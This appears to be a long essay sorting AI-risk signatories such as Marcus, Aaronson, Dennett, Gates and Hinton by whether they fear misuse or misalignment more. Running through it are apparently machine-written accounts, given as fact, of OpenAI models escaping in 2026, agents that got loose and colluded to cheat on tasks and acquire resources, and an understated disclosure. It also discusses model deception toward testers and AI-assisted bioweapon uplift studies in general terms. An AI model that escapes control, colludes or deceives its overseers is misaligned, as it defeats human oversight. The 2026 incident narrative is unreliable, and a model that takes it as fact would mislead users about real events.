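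Barto worried about propagandists as well as badly chosen objectives, and he did not tell his interviewer that such an objective would lead to extinction. His later comments were similarly restrained. In March 2025, the main professional society for computing announced that he and Richard Sutton had won the Turing Award (ACM, 2025). On that occasion, the two criticised companies for releasing AI products to millions of people without enough testing and for caring too much about profit. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* contrasted their criticism with warnings about doomsday or a "killer AGI".

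In an interview after the award (Brodsky, *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*), Barto called alignment "a non-trivial problem" and said he had no prescription for it. He also saw no use in making human-level intelligence a goal. He clearly takes misalignment seriously as a technical problem, but he hasn't called it the worst catastrophe, so the safest label is "no clear record."

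### The limits of 37 answers

The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose, for illustration, that the "large majority" was 30 of the 37 contributors. The share of everyone emailed who held the majority's view could then be anywhere from 21 percent, if all 106 people who didn't contribute expected an apocalypse, to 95 percent, if none of them did. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the study can't narrow the range much.

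Self-selection could have pushed the result in either direction. The most frightened signatories may have been the most eager to talk, or people may have volunteered because they were annoyed that the press had taken them for doomsayers. The extra emails to MIT also gave that university more weight in the study than it had among the early signatories.

The way the interviews were conducted probably matters more. Struckman and Kupiec wanted to find out what worried people beyond existential threats, and they concentrated on immediate and "non-theoretical" concerns. That was a sensible way to fill a gap in the news coverage, but the prominence of jobs and misinformation partly reflects the interviewers' choice of topics. They didn't ask people to rank all their fears by severity, and neither form had a question about effective altruism.

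The results also may not apply to the Statement on AI Risk, which came out after the interviews. People who only wanted AI development to slow down had a reason to sign the pause letter, whereas the later statement explicitly mentioned extinction. Vardi's case suggests that some people signed the statement without thinking extinction likely, but one case can't show how common that was.

The interviews ended in early May 2023, before there was much evidence about AI agents acting on their own, so some of the 37 may have changed their minds since. After two OpenAI models escaped in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that experts still didn't think current systems could make humanity lose control,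 but that some agents had begun to resemble the rogue AI that people fear.

### Gary Marcus and "mediocre AI"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, signed the pause letter and explained his reasons the day before its planned release. He argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. He thought large language models had little to do with AGI, and he didn't see machines rapidly improving themselves as an immediate possibility. His near-term worry was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that companies deploy widely and connect to the outside world.

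Marcus's argument is about power, which often depends on access. A single fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Marcus pointed to a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, even though the models still made things up. OpenAI had also reported that a model tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA for it. Marcus thought criminals could use such a system to cause all kinds of mayhem.

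Unlike most of the misuse described in the interviews, his examples included mass death. He suggested that terrorists with help from language models, perhaps combined with AI-generated propaganda, might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. Civilisation could break down, even if some humans survived. He didn't know how likely this was, and said the 1 percent chance he had suggested on Twitter was only a thought experiment.

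He took misalignment seriously as well. He called control "the real issue", said people had little control over existing systems, and expected future ones to be even harder to control. When a Google researcher asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers, he called the question a distraction, arguing that doctors should treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. Similarly, he thought that criticising people for focusing on the wrong AI dangers helped nobody.

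In June 2023 he told an interviewer that he wasn't "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. He was more worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control very well, with risks that were "maybe not literally existential" (Taipei Times, 2023). So he signed the pause letter fearing catastrophe but doubting extinction, much as Schneier signed the Statement on AI Risk.

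Marcus's position had changed little by the end of 2025. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported his view that "you can't really align" large language models, and that they would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, although AGI could. He had already used the phrase "dress rehearsal" in March 2023, also to suggest that failing to control a weaker technology bodes badly for controlling a stronger one. His case for worrying about present systems doesn't depend on his being right about the limits of language models, since a more capable system with the same access would be at least as dangerous in the wrong hands.

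The 2026 articles on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page deal with more ordinary problems. In April he gave nine reasons why AI wasn't going to take people's jobs yet, so he disagrees with Vardi about the harm Vardi fears most. In May he and two co-authors complained that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them. Neither headline suggests that he now ranks catastrophes differently. "Both" is still the best label for Marcus, with a note that he considered misuse more urgent in 2023. Someone who gives more weight to his warnings about criminals and terrorists could reasonably put misuse first.

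## Scott Aaronson and Daniel Dennett on people as the nearer danger

In 2023 Marcus considered misuse the more urgent danger, but he didn't say how long the other dangers would take to arrive. Two signatories of the Statement on AI Risk said more about which danger would come first. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, expected people to turn AI into a threat to humanity long before AI could threaten humanity on its own. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University who died in 2024, thought people were already using AI to make the most dangerous objects in history.

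### "Orthodox" and "reform" alignment

In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that November, and in it he described two camps that "despise each other". People in AI ethics worried mostly about biased systems and greedy companies, while people in AI alignment worried about a superintelligence that kills everyone. Aaronson said he had never fully accepted "orthodox" alignment, whose leading figure is Yudkowsky, but now subscribed to a "reform" version.

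Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment*, a blog post from the same month, lists eight differences between the two.

| Issue | Orthodox view | Reform view |
|---|---|---|
| What decides humanity's fate | A few elite engineers in the next decade or two | AI along with war, climate and politics, which all affect one another |
| Persuading the public | Of limited value | Close to a moral duty |
| Source of the danger | A misaligned AI that deceives people while working to destroy them | Possibly that, but at least as much powerful AI in the hands of bad people |
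| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to find out which safety ideas work |
| Speed | An AI goes from seeming harmless to plotting murder within hours or days | A slow trainwreck that informed people see coming but can't agree to stop |
| A drastic act to stop anyone building a misaligned AI | Possibly necessary | Might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent |
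| Mainstream science | Too slow to rely on | Needs to join the effort |
| Power of pure intelligence | Enough to get whatever resources it needs | Limited by the need for electricity, physical access and probably human allies |

Aaronson wrote that he and other reformers expected AI weaponised by bad people to "pose existential risks much earlier in any case". In the comments under the post, he put the chance of human extinction in the next century, from all causes, at one in six or more. He thought people misusing AI, or allying themselves with it, were "far more likely" to cause extinction than an AI acting alone. He guessed that AI able to destroy the world with the help of bad people would come decades before AI able to do it without them.

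His reason was mostly the physical difficulty. He thought that for at least a century, an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to use familiar means such as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that turning a plan on a computer into a real weapon would be very hard. A human accomplice could do much of the physical work.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the first four rows were roughly right, if a little lopsided, and that the other four misdescribed the orthodox view. He thought the gap would be closer to one year than to decades. He put the chance that people would destroy the world during that year at about 5 percent, far below his estimate of the risk from misaligned AI.

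Much of their disagreement depends on how long the gap is between when people could use AI to destroy the world and when an AI could do it unaided. If people had a 5 percent chance of destroying the world each year and the gap lasted twenty years, the chance that they would do it within the gap would be about 64 percent. If the gap lasted one year, the chance would be only 5 percent. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous bad actors are in any given year and still disagree about which danger is greater.

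### A hidden mark in AI-written text

Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a defence against misuse. Most of the harmful uses he could think of for a language model depended on hiding the model's involvement, such as a student passing off an AI-written essay as their own, a government flooding blogs with propaganda, or someone imitating another person's writing to incriminate them. A reliable way to recognise text written by AI would make all of these harder.

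A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each next token is, and the company's software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson proposed replacing the random choice with one that looks random but depends on a secret key. The software would use the key to score every short run of tokens, and when several next tokens were equally probable, it would pick the one that gave the highest score.

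A reader notices nothing, because the probabilities stay the same. Someone with the key can add up the scores, and an improbably high total shows that the text came from the model. In prototype tests, a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. The watermark survives small edits, but a user can remove it by having another AI paraphrase the text.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor without watermarks. Google DeepMind adopted a similar one but restricted who could check for the mark. According to Aaronson's *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that it was marking its models' text with a descendant of his method, apparently to comply with European rules, and that it would let anyone check. The four-year delay fits his view that incentives can block a safety measure even when people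 know how to build it.

Aaronson also worked on misalignment. In his 2022 lecture, he suggested training a secret shutdown command into an AI that it couldn't find by examining itself. His choice of projects therefore doesn't show which danger he feared more.

### Why Aaronson wasn't terrified

Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, from March 2023, is mostly about misalignment. In what he called an emotional answer, he wrote that fearing a being because it is alien and clever reminded him of his childhood bullies and of regimes that persecuted intellectuals. This explains why he disliked the orthodox view, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

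Aaronson also questioned the orthogonality thesis, on which the orthodox case relies. It holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about making paper clips. He accepted that this was possible but doubted that it would happen easily. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that an AI that had mastered moral philosophy might come to question its goal. A reader pointed out that evolution gave people their empathy, whereas engineers will have to supply an AI's basic drives. Aaronson called the comment "very well-said". The objection is a serious difficulty for his argument, because learning may improve the goals only of a mind that already cares about others.

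Aaronson estimated a probability of around 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role" in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play such a role in saving humanity. The 2 percent includes misuse, so his estimate for misalignment alone can't have been higher. The figure is much lower than his one in six for extinction from all causes because he expected AI to be involved in almost any future catastrophe, but not necessarily as the main cause.

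The post doesn't rank misuse against misalignment. Neither do Aaronson's slides *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), from a talk he gave on 7 May, about three weeks before the Statement on AI Risk appeared. He puts "AI-dystopia" on one side and "paperclipalypse" on the other, and advises: "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!"

### Dennett's counterfeit people

Dennett's essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* came out in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement. He used "counterfeit people" to mean AI characters that pass for human online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his claim that they are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and human freedom.

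In the comparison with money, a forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, but once forgeries are common, everyone has a reason to doubt real notes too. Similarly, if any stranger online might be a machine, people have less reason to believe strangers who are human. These fakes work because people readily treat anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and desires, a habit that Dennett had written about for decades and called the intentional stance.

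Dennett then extended the argument to politics. Democracy requires the informed consent of the governed, he argued, and counterfeit people would confuse voters and play on their fears until they accepted "our own subjugation" (quoted in Wadler, 2023, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*).

Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, as the law does with counterfeit money. *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, from Philosophical Disquisitions, reports that he called for a total ban and the harshest morally permissible punishments, which for him excluded death. It also suggests that his alarm may have come partly from DigiDan, a project that produced an AI imitation of him. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, found it notable that Dennett was so scathing about AI researchers, many of whom admired him, and about companies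 such as Google and OpenAI.

One sentence in the essay makes it hard to say whether Dennett feared misuse or loss of control. He wrote that if we allow the most powerful "people, corporations, and governments to control our attention, these systems will control us". This could mean that the systems themselves end up in charge, but the more natural reading is that the powerful use them to rule everyone else. On that reading, Dennett feared misuse, because the public loses control of its government but the owners could still switch the systems off.

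"Misuse first" is the best label for Dennett, although it doesn't fit every case he wanted to ban. A company might sell a lifelike chatbot only to make money, and any damage to public trust would then be a by-product, much like the harm Vardi saw in profit-driven algorithms. But Dennett compared the makers to counterfeiters and considered their product more dangerous than anything else people had made. He feared for freedom and civilisation more than for the survival of the species.

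### Aaronson's position since 2025

Aaronson pays more attention to misaligned systems in his recent writing. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Theory and AI Alignment*, he said that any model from a reputable company will have told its testers that it loves humans and would never help build a biological weapon. He wanted to know whether the model would still behave that way after release or was telling the testers what they wanted to hear while it waited for a better moment.

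In March 2026 Aaronson recalled how he and others used to tell Yudkowsky's circle that they had read too much science fiction, and said it was time to retire that argument for good. He was responding to the Pentagon's attempt to override Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, a dispute more about who commands an AI than about whether it obeys. The same month, in *Movie Review*, Aaronson (2026) praised a documentary for its message that even well-meaning technology leaders can't escape a race to the bottom on their own.

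Aaronson called that summer's break-ins by AI agents "exactly the sort of thing that the rationalists were ridiculed for predicting". The rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, overlap with effective altruism. Aaronson was somewhat reassured that the agents were only cheating on benchmarks and had no strange goals of their own. By September he was less guarded. Computer scientists used to say they would panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved major mathematical problems, and in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) replied that "the wild prophecies have come true".

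Aaronson is plainly more worried about misaligned systems than he was, but he hasn't said that they now worry him more than bad people do. His latest clear comparison dates from November 2022, when he judged misuse far more likely than misalignment to cause extinction. Extinction is equally bad whoever causes it, so that judgement puts him under "misuse first". But it is four years old, and a reader who gives more weight to his 2026 posts could reasonably choose "both".

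It is also debatable whether Aaronson counts as outside EA. He has known Yudkowsky since about 2006. In a comment under his post *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, he argued that Yudkowsky could deserve lasting credit for seeing the importance of alignment decades early, however overconfident he was. But Aaronson kept his distance for most of that time, because the field had no experiments or mathematical theory to show people when they were wrong. He says systems such as GPT-3 changed this. When he signed the Statement, he was on leave at OpenAI. He has since received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving for an alignment group at his university, where he already had tenure. He belongs on the list with these ties stated, though a strict reader would leave him out.

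### Whether misuse would give warning of misalignment

Aaronson was somewhat reassured because he expected the lesser dangers to arrive first. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he predicted that people would use AI to help plan terrorist attacks, but that the damage would at first be "far, far short of the destruction of civilization". He thought strong restrictions would then become politically possible. Dennett also saw people as the nearer danger but was less hopeful. He wanted the law in place before the damage was done, and feared it was already too late. If he was right about counterfeit people, misuse would also weaken the public debate that a society needs to act on a warning.

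A warning about misuse may not be a warning about misalignment. If terrorists used an AI model to plan an attack, investigators would learn that the model was capable and that its safeguards were weak, and the government might require companies to vet their users. But nobody would learn whether a more capable model would pursue goals of its own. The attack might even give people false reassurance about that, because the model did what its users asked.

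Filan also objected that the really frightening systems would differ from present ones because they could anticipate and deceive their overseers. Aaronson answered that deceit would develop gradually, like other abilities. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and GPT revealed the trick by naming the crucial condition "not five". Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's deceit and expected to see the elementary-school version next. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity would probably be doomed if an AI instead went straight from harmless to secretly plotting.

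This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on harmful people coming first, because the warning now comes from clumsy AI systems. The events of 2026 support it more than the original version. In their review of the year, Yudkowsky and Soares describe agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Aaronson's guess of "decades" concerned AI that could destroy the world, so these incidents don't refute it. But they show that misbehavior by AI systems can serve as a warning even if terrorists haven't caused harm first. OpenAI didn't disclose the problem to the public until the end of July, and its first account understated how serious it was.

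Testers catch the models that deceive clumsily, so if they catch fewer in future, the models have become either more honest or better at hiding their deception, and behaviour alone may not show which. One way around this is to look inside the model. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson described an experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt in which a model prompted to give false answers still represented the true ones in its inner layers. He found this exciting, but said there was no known reason why it had to work and that it might not carry over to other cases. In 2025 he was still worried that methods that work only by trial and error would fail against a superintelligence.

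## Martin Rees, Eric Horvitz and Bill Gates on engineered disease

Aaronson and Dennett both expected people to do serious damage with AI before AI did any on its own. Neither said much about disease, but a deliberately released pathogen is one of the few kinds of misuse that could kill as many people as a world war. Three signatories of the Statement on AI Risk are well known for worrying about it: the astronomer Martin Rees, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and isn't a scientist. But only Gates has made statements that support listing him under "misuse first", and only since the autumn of 2026.

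### Rees puts biology first, but not because of AI

Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal for thirty years and has written about man-made catastrophe since his book *Our Final Century* (2003). That year he gave even odds that a single case of "bioterror or bio-error" would kill a million people by 2020, a prediction the New Statesman recalled when reviewing a later book. Whether he was right depends on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident, which would count as bio-error.

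Rees argues that a country that wants an atomic bomb needs large, specialised plants that inspectors can find, whereas biotechnology uses small equipment that also has innocent uses. He repeated this argument in *On the Future* (2018) and in a University of Bath lecture, *The World in 2050 and Beyond* (2017), where he warned that technical skill doesn't guarantee a balanced mind. "The global village will have its village idiots and they'll have global range," he said.

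Rees once told Scientific American that bioerror and bioterror "rank highest on my personal risk register" for the next 10 to 20 years. This is weaker support for "misuse first" than it appears, because he was talking about biotechnology in general, including gene editing and experiments that give viruses new abilities, and not about AI. The ranking is also limited to that period, and it combines attacks with accidents such as laboratory leaks, which aren't misuse because nobody intends them.

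He joined the two again in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, where he said he feared the misuse of biological, cyber and AI technology "by error or by design". He also thought it "most unlikely" that the human species would be wiped out. The even odds in his 2003 book were for the survival of our present civilisation, which could collapse and leave billions of people alive, though headlines such as Salon's *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving* (2018) present them as odds for humanity.

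Rees discussed AI on the podcast Keen On America after Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, and the host's notes describe him as "very skeptical" about an AI takeover. He was more concerned that people depend on global networks for electricity and communication. If cyberattacks or malfunctions disabled those networks, he thought society could break down within "two or three days".

*On the Future* is less dismissive of misaligned systems. Rees reported that some experts wanted guidelines for AI in case a machine developed a mind of its own, while others worried more about real stupidity than about artificial intelligence. He didn't firmly side with either group. He also expected electronic minds to outlast human ones in the very distant future, mostly away from Earth, but he didn't describe this as a disaster.

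Rees fits best under "something else". He fears the fragility of a crowded, connected world, where the effects of one mistake or malicious act can spread everywhere. A reader who thinks Rees's fear of bioterror should count whether or not the attacker uses AI could put him under "misuse first". Putting him under misalignment would be much harder to justify.

Rees counts as outside effective altruism, although he has a tie to it through the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which he co-founded with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. He had published his main argument years before effective altruism had a name.

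### How AI could widen access

AI matters to Rees's argument because small equipment doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to use it, and AI might supply some of the missing skill.

Few people want to start an epidemic, and few have the training, so very few have both the motive and the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would release a plague if they could, and that one in 100,000 has the skill. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people with both in a world of eight billion is 0.08, which probably means nobody. If AI gave the skill to one person in 1,000, the expected number would be eight. Nobody knows the real figures, and skill and malice are probably related, because years of scientific training may put off many would-be attackers. But the calculation shows why someone might worry more about a chatbot that helps beginners a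 little than about one that helps experts a lot.

Much of the relevant information has been public for years, but a language model could still help by finding it, explaining it at the reader's level, and suggesting why an attempt failed. Gates relied on this difference between having information and being able to use it when he argued, in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), that AI would let criminals with very little skill attack people, businesses and governments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the US Senate a similar warning about biology in 2023, and Hinton has spoken of engineered viruses.

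Specialised design tools are a separate worry because they might let a trained biologist make something that no one could have made before, though they are of little use to a beginner.

An AI system could contribute to this danger by doing exactly what a user wanted, without having goals of its own. A scientist can therefore sign a statement about extinction, fear a man-made plague most, and expect AI always to remain an obedient tool. Better obedience to users would make this danger worse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued about alignment in general. The usual safeguard is a model that refuses some of its users, but anyone who can download a model's weights may be able to train the refusals away.

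### What novices have managed with a model's help

Early studies were fairly reassuring. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that plans for a mock biological attack were not significantly more workable when teams used a chatbot than when they used only the internet. Both the models and the tests have improved greatly since then.

In April 2025 Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions matched to their specialities, got 22 percent right on average. OpenAI's o3 model got 44 percent. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the Statement on AI Risk, helped to produce the test, but the experts' low scores are hard to attribute to bias, though they suggest that the questions were unusually difficult.

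A month later Anthropic reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the company's newest model, Claude Opus 4, scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that the model would give real help to novices, and it released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. That statement doesn't mean Anthropic had found a novice who could make a weapon.

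Two studies from early 2026 compared novices with and without AI more directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts working without AI. Most of the novices with language models said the safeguards caused them little difficulty.

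The other study took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks on safe tasks that resembled steps in working with viruses. About four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the group without it.

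Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

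Sceptics had predicted a gap between answering questions and doing the work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of the necessary skill is tacit, learned through practice and from colleagues and hard to write down. Even state programmes with large budgets struggled when they lost experienced staff or kept their teams apart. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody. On this view, a chatbot mostly helps with a lack of written information, which was never the main obstacle.

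Brent and McKelvey of RAND disagreed in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They thought developers had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier when they judged their models safe, and that models could already put much of this knowledge into words. The laboratory trial gives this view little support but doesn't refute it, since the novices used models from mid-2025 and later ones are far more capable.

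There is also some evidence from real use. In December 2026 Gates cited a September report by Anthropic describing five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) says that one case involved a researcher who spent weeks on bird-flu experiments, and another involved someone who hid their identity while working on toxins for a national programme. These are reasons to worry about misuse, but the people in those two cases apparently had training or government backing, so they aren't examples of AI turning a beginner into a bioterrorist.

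The evidence overall supports serious worry, but not the claim that a novice can now make a biological weapon. Models clearly help untrained people answer hard questions and write better plans. The best laboratory trial didn't show that they also help with hands-on lab work, and it tested models that are now more than a year old.

### Horvitz works on misuse without ranking it first

Horvitz trained as both a doctor and a computer scientist and has worked on AI since the 1980s, long before effective altruism began. He is the most senior scientist at a company with a large financial interest in AI. His concern about biology is practical. In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, which he wrote with Bruce Wittmann and others. The study tested the software that companies selling made-to-order DNA use to check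 for dangerous orders, and found that it missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After the developers improved the software, it caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

The study shows that Horvitz considers deliberate misuse of AI in biology a real possibility and thinks people can defend against it. It doesn't show that he fears misuse more than anything else. He may have chosen the project because he could make progress on it, as Aaronson may have done with his watermark.

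Horvitz's other statements are also mostly about misuse. In *On the Horizon* (2022), a paper about deepfakes that can hold a conversation, he warned of a world in which people can't tell fact from fiction. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, the *Guardian* reported that he was worried about disinformation, manipulation and malicious uses of AI in biology.

Horvitz used to be confident that people would keep control of AI. In January 2015 the BBC quoted him on the fear that they would lose control of some kinds of it: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected developers to take precautions. As president of the main American society for AI research, he had organised a 2008 panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were generally sceptical about a large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on how to prevent complex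 systems from behaving unexpectedly.

Eight years after the BBC interview, Horvitz signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. He may have changed his mind about control, been thinking of biological attacks, or agreed with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war without expecting extinction, as Schneier did. His signature alone doesn't show which. That spring he told *Fortune* that he would prefer faster research to a six-month pause, which is consistent with all three explanations.

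"No clear record" is the right label for Horvitz, with a note that the specific harms he describes are mostly deliberate. It is fair to cite him as a scientist who fears misuse, but he has not said that he considers it the worst danger.

### Gates from 2015 to the summer of 2026

In the same week the BBC quoted Horvitz, Gates took the opposite view. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and didn't understand why some people weren't. He thought the problem was a few decades away.

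In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has begun*, Gates accepted that AI systems might "run out of control" but thought the advances of the previous few months had made the problem no more urgent. He said books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark had helped shape his thinking. Bostrom's work also influenced many effective altruists, so Gates's ideas about control aren't wholly independent of the movement's. His fear of epidemics came separately from his charity's work on global health, and he gave a well-known talk about epidemics in 2015.

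Gates published *The risks of AI are real but manageable* in July 2023, about six weeks after the Statement on AI Risk appeared. The essay discusses five problems: deepfakes and misinformation, attacks on people and governments, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and students who no longer learn to write. Only the first two are mainly about deliberate harm, so the essay doesn't support the view that misuse is his main fear. He mentions bioterror only once, when arguing that a pause wouldn't work because people who want to use AI "to design nuclear weapons and bioterror attacks" wouldn't stop.

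He also asked what would happen if a "super AI" set its own goals and they conflicted with humanity's. He called such questions profound but set them aside to write about risks that were "already present or soon will be". He chose those risks for their urgency and never said which danger would be worst.

Gates came closer to a ranking in his 2026 annual letter (reprinted in Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*). He named two main challenges for the coming decade, "use of AI by bad actors" and upheaval in employment. He thought that a non-government group using open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon was an even greater risk than a natural pandemic. He expected AI to exceed human abilities but didn't mention that people might lose control of it, so the letter doesn't show that he ranked bioterror above misalignment.

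By August Gates no longer thought loss of control was far off. He told GeekWire that the AI industry had once said it would stop and think if AI made biological weapons easier to build, made cyberattacks easier, made people emotionally dependent on it, destroyed large numbers of jobs, or escaped control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. In GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words*, he added that he had expected lack of control "many years from now" but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. He had been listening to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who thought advanced models might work against their developers.

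Gates had also changed his mind about slowing AI down. In 2023 he had cited the persistence of terrorists and criminals as an argument against a pause. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he didn't expect one. That month, "both" would have been the natural label for him.

### Why "misuse first" fits Gates now

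Gates's remarks that autumn focused on people misusing AI. On NBC's *Meet the Press* in September, he said that AI was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths, though it would be "pretty hard to get to 100%" of humanity. Reyes (2026), in *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns*, quotes him as saying there had never been a weapon as powerful as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". This is a claim about how severe misuse could be, and it doesn't directly compare misuse with a takeover, since a takeover isn't a weapon.

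Two days later, *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that AI had crossed the danger thresholds for biology and cyberattacks early in the year. The biology claim goes further than published studies of novices can support, unless he meant the cautious threshold that companies use, which is crossed when they can no longer rule out that AI would provide serious help.

In December Gates sent an open letter to the incoming Congress. Faisal reports that he was warning about "human bad actors" who gain abilities that only major nations used to have, not about machines turning against humanity. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists seven steps, one of which would fund defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Another would require safety tests and reports of serious incidents for powerful models, which could catch misaligned systems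 as well as dangerous tools.

Gates's most detailed proposal is also aimed at misuse. He told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any AI model able to design new molecules, including free ones, and that the rules should stop companies from copying a model and removing the monitoring. He wished it were easier to tell someone who wants to design a drug from someone who wants to design a weapon. That difficulty lies in judging users' intentions, since the model would work as intended for both.

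"Misuse first" is therefore the best label for Gates at the end of 2026, though since August he has also treated loss of control as a present danger. A reader who gives the August interviews as much weight as his later remarks could still choose "both". He should not be included in any count of scientists, and we can't infer from his 2026 statements what he meant when he signed in 2023. The essay he wrote in the summer of 2023 suggests he was thinking about a long list of manageable problems, with engineered disease somewhere in the middle.

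## Geoffrey Hinton on urgent misuse and later takeover

By the end of 2026 Gates was mostly talking about people who misuse AI. Geoffrey Hinton appears to have moved in the opposite direction. When he left Google in May 2023 he worried publicly about "bad actors", and by September 2026 he was explaining how an AI might get rid of people without any bad actor involved. Hinton says he wanted to warn about takeover from the start. His other interviews mostly support this, though several could leave a reader thinking that he fears misuse most.

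Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, spent about fifty years developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and, with John Hopfield, the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He signed both the Statement on AI Risk and the Superintelligence Statement.

Hinton counts as outside effective altruism and came to his concern mainly through his own field. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they can share whatever any one of them learns, and this convinced him that AI would become much more intelligent than people. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes his comparison to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it. He admits that others saw the danger about twenty years earlier, so he may have heard the argument long before he believed it. The New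 Yorker noted that he no longer has a financial stake in AI's success.

### "Bad actors" in May 2023

Hinton spoke to several news organisations in the first two days of May 2023. He told the New York Times that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". According to Taylor, he also said he regretted his life's work because people might misuse AI. These remarks alone would place him among the scientists who fear misuse rather than misalignment.

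But he also described a danger that doesn't involve bad actors. He told MIT Technology Review that AI systems would soon be much more intelligent than people, and asked, "How do we survive that?"

His answer to the BBC combined the two fears. In what he called a "nightmare scenario", someone like Vladimir Putin would give robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and the robots might conclude that they needed more power. Putin would be to blame for a reckless decision, but he wouldn't have asked the robots to seek power and could lose his own. Although a malicious person would trigger the harm, it would come from a goal that no person chose, so this borderline case is closer to misalignment.

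Hinton explains in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that he left Google because he wanted to "blow the whistle" and say that people should worry seriously about how to stop "these things", meaning AI systems. In October 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that AI would be very good at manipulating people, because it would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Fortune (2024) reported that he also imagined AI systems writing code to change how they learn. Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk between the May and October interviews, so he very probably had takeover in mind as well as misuse.

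### Two kinds of risk during Nobel week

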